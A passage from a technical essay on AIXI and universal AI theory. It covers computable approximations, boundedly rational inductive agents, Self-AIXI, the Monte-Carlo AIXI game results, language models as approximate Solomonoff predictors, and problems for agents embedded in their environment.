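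Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine. The comparison slightly overstates the theory's usefulness to designers, because engineers can calculate the limit on an engine's efficiency. An engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work, so they can measure how far a real engine falls short. No general method computes AIXI's score to a known accuracy, so a designer usually can't tell whether a program is near that upper limit or far below it.

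Computable policies can in principle score close to the optimum. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that for any policy and any tolerance ε, some computable policy has a Legg-Hutter score within ε of the original's. In the proof, the computable policy takes its first *k* actions from a table that stores the original policy's action for every possible history, then repeats one action forever. The number *k* is large enough that rewards after cycle *k* carry less than a share ε of the total discount weight. The two policies earn the same up to cycle *k*, so their scores differ by less than ε.

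With a discount factor of 0.9, about 12% of the weight remains after 20 cycles, so a table of AIXI's first 20 actions guarantees a score within about 0.12 of AIXI's. If each cycle has four possible percepts, the table needs an entry for every sequence of up to 19 percepts, or about 370 billion entries. To guarantee a score within 0.01, the table must cover 44 actions, which takes about 10<sup>26</sup> entries.

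The theorem shows that the right table exists but not how to fill it in, and no single program can fill it in for every *k*. It also doesn't show that approximations tend to improve, because the same proof gives a computable policy almost as bad as the agent that minimizes reward. A program that repeats one action forever after cycle 20 has little in common with an agent that learns.

Genewein and colleagues describe the Legg-Hutter score as continuous and expect it to rise with more computing and data if the algorithms are right. But under Leike and Hutter's contrived prior, described earlier, the first action almost entirely determines the score, so every deterministic policy scores at least 0.99 or at most 0.01. A policy that tosses a coin to choose its first action would score between those values, but the example shows that the score's definition doesn't guarantee smooth progress.

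It is also unclear whether the unbounded optimum is a useful guide to designing agents with limited computing. Genewein and colleagues concede that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains in intelligence. They add that giving brute-force search more computing fails in chess and virtually every other domain beyond toy problems. Breakthroughs have come from better priors, rules of thumb, and learned estimates that replace part of the search.

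In 1995, Russell and Subramanian believed that simple designs which would choose perfectly if they ran infinitely fast may be poor starting points for finding the best program on a real machine. They called this belief unproven, and it still is. The timed game described earlier is a small example of it, since the deepest search comes closest to perfect play but earns nothing.

### Betting on the digits of π

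Some critics go further and argue that limited computing changes what good reasoning is. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers a choice between a bet that pays the 10<sup>100</sup>th binary digit of π (0 or 1) and an option that pays 0.6 for certain. Under standard decision theory, an agent should work out the digit and take the bet if it is 1. AIXI could do this, since the rule for the digits is short and it has unlimited computing time. No real agent can, and most people would say it should take the 0.6. Standard theory doesn't support that advice because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every mathematical consequence of what it knows.

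Probability theory itself assumes unlimited computing. Someone who hasn't tried to factor 437 might reasonably give a 70% chance that it is prime. But 437 is 19 × 23, so the laws of probability require a chance of zero. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes that estimates made with limited computing can't be expected to follow those laws, because following them takes computation. If so, a bounded agent's beliefs need their own rules and can't be treated merely as approximations of AIXI's.

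Oesterheld and colleagues propose such rules for an agent that faces one decision after another. In round *t* the agent picks an option, estimates its reward as α<sub>*t*</sub>, and receives a reward *r*<sub>*t*</sub> between 0 and 1. It also has a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis *h* is a method that, in every round, recommends an option and gives a number *h*<sub>*t*</sub>, called its promise. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

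1. It does not overestimate in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\alpha_t - r_t\right)\;\le\;0$$

2. It has a reason for every hypothesis it keeps rejecting. Suppose that *h* promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent must then have followed *h* in a set *M* of test rounds, and the rewards there must have fallen short of the promises by an ever larger total. As *T* runs through the rounds in which the agent rejects *h*,

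$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}\left(r_t - h_t\right)\;\to\;-\infty$$

Suppose the bet lets the agent choose in each round *t* between a known amount *x*<sub>*t*</sub> and the 2<sup>*t*</sup>th binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly that reward. Because the reward always matches the promise, the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimate is at least *x*<sub>*t*</sub>.

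A second hypothesis always recommends betting on the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests earn 0.5 on average. After a thousand tests the hypothesis is about 10 ahead of its promises, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on push the estimate up towards ½. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must actually earn at least the larger of *x*<sub>*t*</sub> and ½ on average. It can do that only by betting on the digit when *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is below ½ and almost always declining when it is above, so it has learned to treat the digit as a fair coin flip even though the digit is mathematically fixed.

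Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build such an agent, by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner makes the agent's choice, pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much goes broke. The agent gives each hypothesis a small allowance every round, for example 1/(*n* · *i*²) to hypothesis *i* in round *n*, so that it never runs out of chances. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, which in this example is about 24 after a million rounds, or 0.00002 per round.

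If each hypothesis needs about *g*(*t*) steps in round *t*, the auction needs *g*(*t*) times a factor that may grow as slowly as the designer likes. Some extra factor is necessary because, apart from trivial cases, no agent that covers all the hypotheses that run within a time limit can itself stay within that limit. The auction's factor can be far smaller than AIXItl's, which is 2<sup>*l*</sup>. But running a single hypothesis can take *g*(*t*) steps, so the agent can consult only a few at first and may take a very long time to reach a good one far down the list.

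The theory also has significant limitations. Its agents care only about the reward in the present round, so they don't plan, whereas planning is most of what AIXI does. The guarantees hold only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell an agent how best to use, for example, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem. The agent also seems to share the weakness of asymptotically optimal agents, because it has to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. If a hypothesis recommends driving off a bridge and promises a reward of 1, a few bad tests aren't enough for the agent to stop testing it.

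The critics have therefore shown that a standard for bounded reasoners can handle a case that the unbounded theory does not cover, but they have not replaced AIXI as a standard for planning. Their theories also lack an upper bound on performance, the one thing AIXI does supply. *ARCHES* says that logical induction, an earlier theory that influenced Oesterheld and colleagues, sets no upper bound on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs.

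### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI plans from scratch in every cycle, and some of its defenders have tried to make this ideal less wasteful. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent called Self-AIXI, which replaces most of this planning with prediction of its own behaviour.

Self-AIXI keeps two mixtures. One is the usual mixture ξ of environments. The other, ζ, is a mixture of policies, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule each time it sees which action it took. After a history *h* it chooses

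$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\, Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$$

where *Q* is the reward it expects if it takes action *a* now and from then on acts as ζ predicts. AIXI maximizes over every future action, and Self-AIXI only over the next one. Its choice is at least as good as the behaviour it had predicted, the choice then becomes evidence about how it behaves, and so the predictions should improve along with the behaviour.

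Self-AIXI can keep choosing a worse action than AIXI even when it knows the rules. Suppose an agent repeatedly plays a two-step game whose rules it already knows. If it goes right, it gets 0.6 at the second step. If it goes left, it must then press one of two buttons, the first of which gives 1 and the second 0. AIXI goes left and presses the first button. Self-AIXI may start out predicting that it would press a button at random, which makes going left worth only 0.5, so it goes right every time. Because it never reaches the buttons, it never finds out that it would have pressed the correct one.

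Catt and colleagues excluded such cases by assumption. They proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward in the mixture converges to AIXI's, on average over the histories Self-AIXI produces, provided that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, its shortfall can't be much larger after actions it doesn't take than after those it does. They conjectured that this condition holds except for exotic classes of environments. They also proved that Self-AIXI is self-optimizing under a further assumption, but hadn't found an interesting class of environments in which all the assumptions hold.

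In 2026, *A Model-Free Universal AI* called the original assumptions unjustified and removed the need for them by adding random exploration. In the two-step game, an agent that sometimes acts at random occasionally goes left. It then chooses to press the first button, and observing this choice raises its estimate for going left above 0.6. With a small fixed exploration rate, this version of Self-AIXI eventually comes within ε of the best possible value in the true environment, where ε depends on that rate.

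Both proofs still require that Self-AIXI's own policy be among those in ζ. The theorems show that prediction can replace much of the planning, but they don't show that Self-AIXI needs less computing than AIXI. Self-AIXI is also incomputable if its environment class is as wide as AIXI's, and computing *Q* in the obvious way requires evaluating every policy in the mixture.

### A version that ran on a workstation

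*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) had earlier given the first practical approximation of AIXI by replacing both of its impossible steps. The paper replaced the mixture over all programs with a mixture of models that predict each bit from at most the last 32 to 96 bits, with more weight on simpler models. An algorithm called context tree weighting computes this mixture exactly and quickly. The paper replaced the full search with random sampling. Before each move, the agent simulates hundreds or thousands of possible futures, each a few cycles long, and more of these simulations try actions that have looked good so far.

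The agent first learned a model of each game by exploring it partly at random. The table shows how much experience and computing the agent needed to play optimally or nearly optimally on a machine with two four-core processors. It also shows the average reward the agent then earned with exploration switched off.

| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Reward per cycle |
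|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze in one dimension | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese Maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

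In Tiger, the agent faces two doors, one hiding gold with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. In the extended version, the agent must also stand up before it can open a door, but can hear the tiger only while sitting. Extended Tiger was the only game in which deep planning clearly helped. A simpler planner, which averaged random futures without building a search tree, earned −0.97, compared with 3.97 for the planner that built one. In the other games, the simpler planner did about as well or slightly worse. Veness and colleagues attributed this to their modest set of tests, in which learning an accurate model mattered more than looking far ahead.

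The hardest test Veness and colleagues ran was a version of Pac-Man with about 10<sup>60</sup> states, in which the agent saw only the walls next to it and a few hints about food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. These results were respectable for their time, and on the smaller games the agent matched or beat the two rival general-purpose learners it was compared with, but all of these games are toy problems by present standards.

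Hardly any of AIXI's optimality carries over to agents with limited computing. Veness and colleagues prove a self-optimizing theorem for an idealised variant of their agent, which mixes countably many environments and plans exactly to the end of its life. The environments must have fixed rules, limited memory, and no mistakes from which the agent can't recover. The program they tested on games uses a continuum of models, samples futures instead of searching them all, and looks only 2 to 12 cycles ahead. Because the agent has little reason to explore with such a short horizon, they made it act at random some of the time. They write that the argument for the actual agent "isn't completely rigorous", so the evidence that this AIXI-based program works comes from its test results.

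Catt and colleagues later added self-prediction to the same program. With 10,000 cycles and 500 simulations per move, the new version averaged 1.08 against the original's −1.0 in Cheese Maze, 0.5 against −0.29 in Tiger, and 0.24 against 0 in the grid. The two versions did not differ significantly in poker or rock-paper-scissors. Each figure comes from a single run, and the original catches up when given more experience and computing.

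### Large predictors

Genewein and colleagues give a newer argument that the ideal is a guide, based on how companies train large language models. During training, a model assigns a probability *p* to what comes next in a text, and its loss is −log<sub>2</sub> *p*. The total loss is also the number of bits the text would take up if compressed using the model's predictions. Solomonoff's predictor is the ideal compressor in this sense, since its expected total loss exceeds that of the true source by no more than about the length of the source's program.

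A network can learn to imitate a Bayesian mixture without calculating one. Suppose a network is trained on many sequences of coin tosses, each from a coin with a different bias, with all biases equally common. After seven heads in eight tosses, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is an 80% chance of heads, which is what Bayes' rule gives for a uniform prior. A network that minimizes its loss has to output 80%, even though nobody programmed it to use Bayes' rule. Genewein and colleagues argue that broader data and larger networks could, in principle, extend this to universal prediction. On this view, training on the internet approximates Solomonoff's predictor, and the approximation improves with scale. Self-AIXI strengthens the argument by showing that a strong enough predictor can also do much of the planning.

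Their argument assumes that the networks are expressive enough and the training methods powerful enough, and they call it neither complete nor conclusive. It is an open question how closely the planning that developers add to language models matches what AIXI would require. They also grant that "arguably modern AI developments are not mainly driven by Universal AI theory". The theory therefore explains after the fact why a successful method might keep working, which is useful but isn't evidence that engineers found the method by aiming at AIXI.

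A network with a fixed number of steps per prediction can't compute a remote digit of π, so however long it trains, the lowest-loss prediction it can make is 50%. Solomonoff's predictor, which learns the rule, would approach certainty. For such questions, training leads to the best prediction the network can make in the time it has. This is the critics' notion of an optimum, and it agrees with Solomonoff's only when the right answer takes little computation.

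### Agents inside the world

AIXI's class of environments contains the computable ones, but AIXI is not computable, so no environment in the class contains AIXI or another agent like it. Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's shortcomings. In a much-discussed example, an approximation of AIXI drops an anvil on its own computer because it does not model that computer as the source of its choices.

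Wyeth expects that a small change to the model will handle such failures. He notes that people survived for thousands of years while believing that the mind is separate from the physical world. This is a fair point about what works in practice, but the theorems still assume that the true environment is in the class, and an environment that contains a second AIXI is not.

Oesterheld and colleagues give a simple example in which being part of the world undermines the idea of a best choice. A safe option gives a reward of 0.5. A second option gives 1 if the agent's own program picks the safe option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is deterministic and knows every logical truth, including what it will do. If it is going to pick the safe option, the second is worth 1 and it should switch. If it is going to pick the second, that option is worth 0 and it should switch back.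 So no such agent can make the choice it considers best. A boundedly rational inductive agent ends up taking the safe option almost always, because following the hypothesis "take the safe option, expect 0.5" always yields the predicted reward. AIXI avoids the paradox only because no environment in its class can compute what AIXI will do.

One repair is to widen the class until it includes the agent, which the reflective oracle described earlier makes possible. Catt and colleagues cite a 2016 proof by Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein that, for a suitable class, the optimal Bayesian agent belongs to the class it reasons about. According to Genewein and colleagues, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about other universal agents. But nobody can build a reflective oracle, so this repair brings the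 theory no closer to real machines.

It also changes what counts as optimal. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that if several of its agents interact and each has a suitable set of candidate predictors, each eventually plays a nearly best response to the others. They therefore approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by changing only its own policy. An equilibrium may not be good for any of the agents. For example, constant betrayal by both players is an equilibrium in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

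Oesterheld and colleagues get a different range of outcomes. Suppose that each player earns 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both betray, while a lone betrayer earns 1 and the victim 0. Two boundedly rational inductive agents can settle into cooperating almost all the time, even though each cares only about the current round. This is possible because a hypothesis that recommends betrayal and predicts a payoff of 0.9 will fail its tests if the other agent tends to betray in the same rounds. Another pair can take turns exploiting each other and average about 0.5 each, and in general any pattern that gives both players more than 0.3 is possible. The criterion guarantees each agent at least 0.3 in the long run, and anything above that depends on the particular pair.
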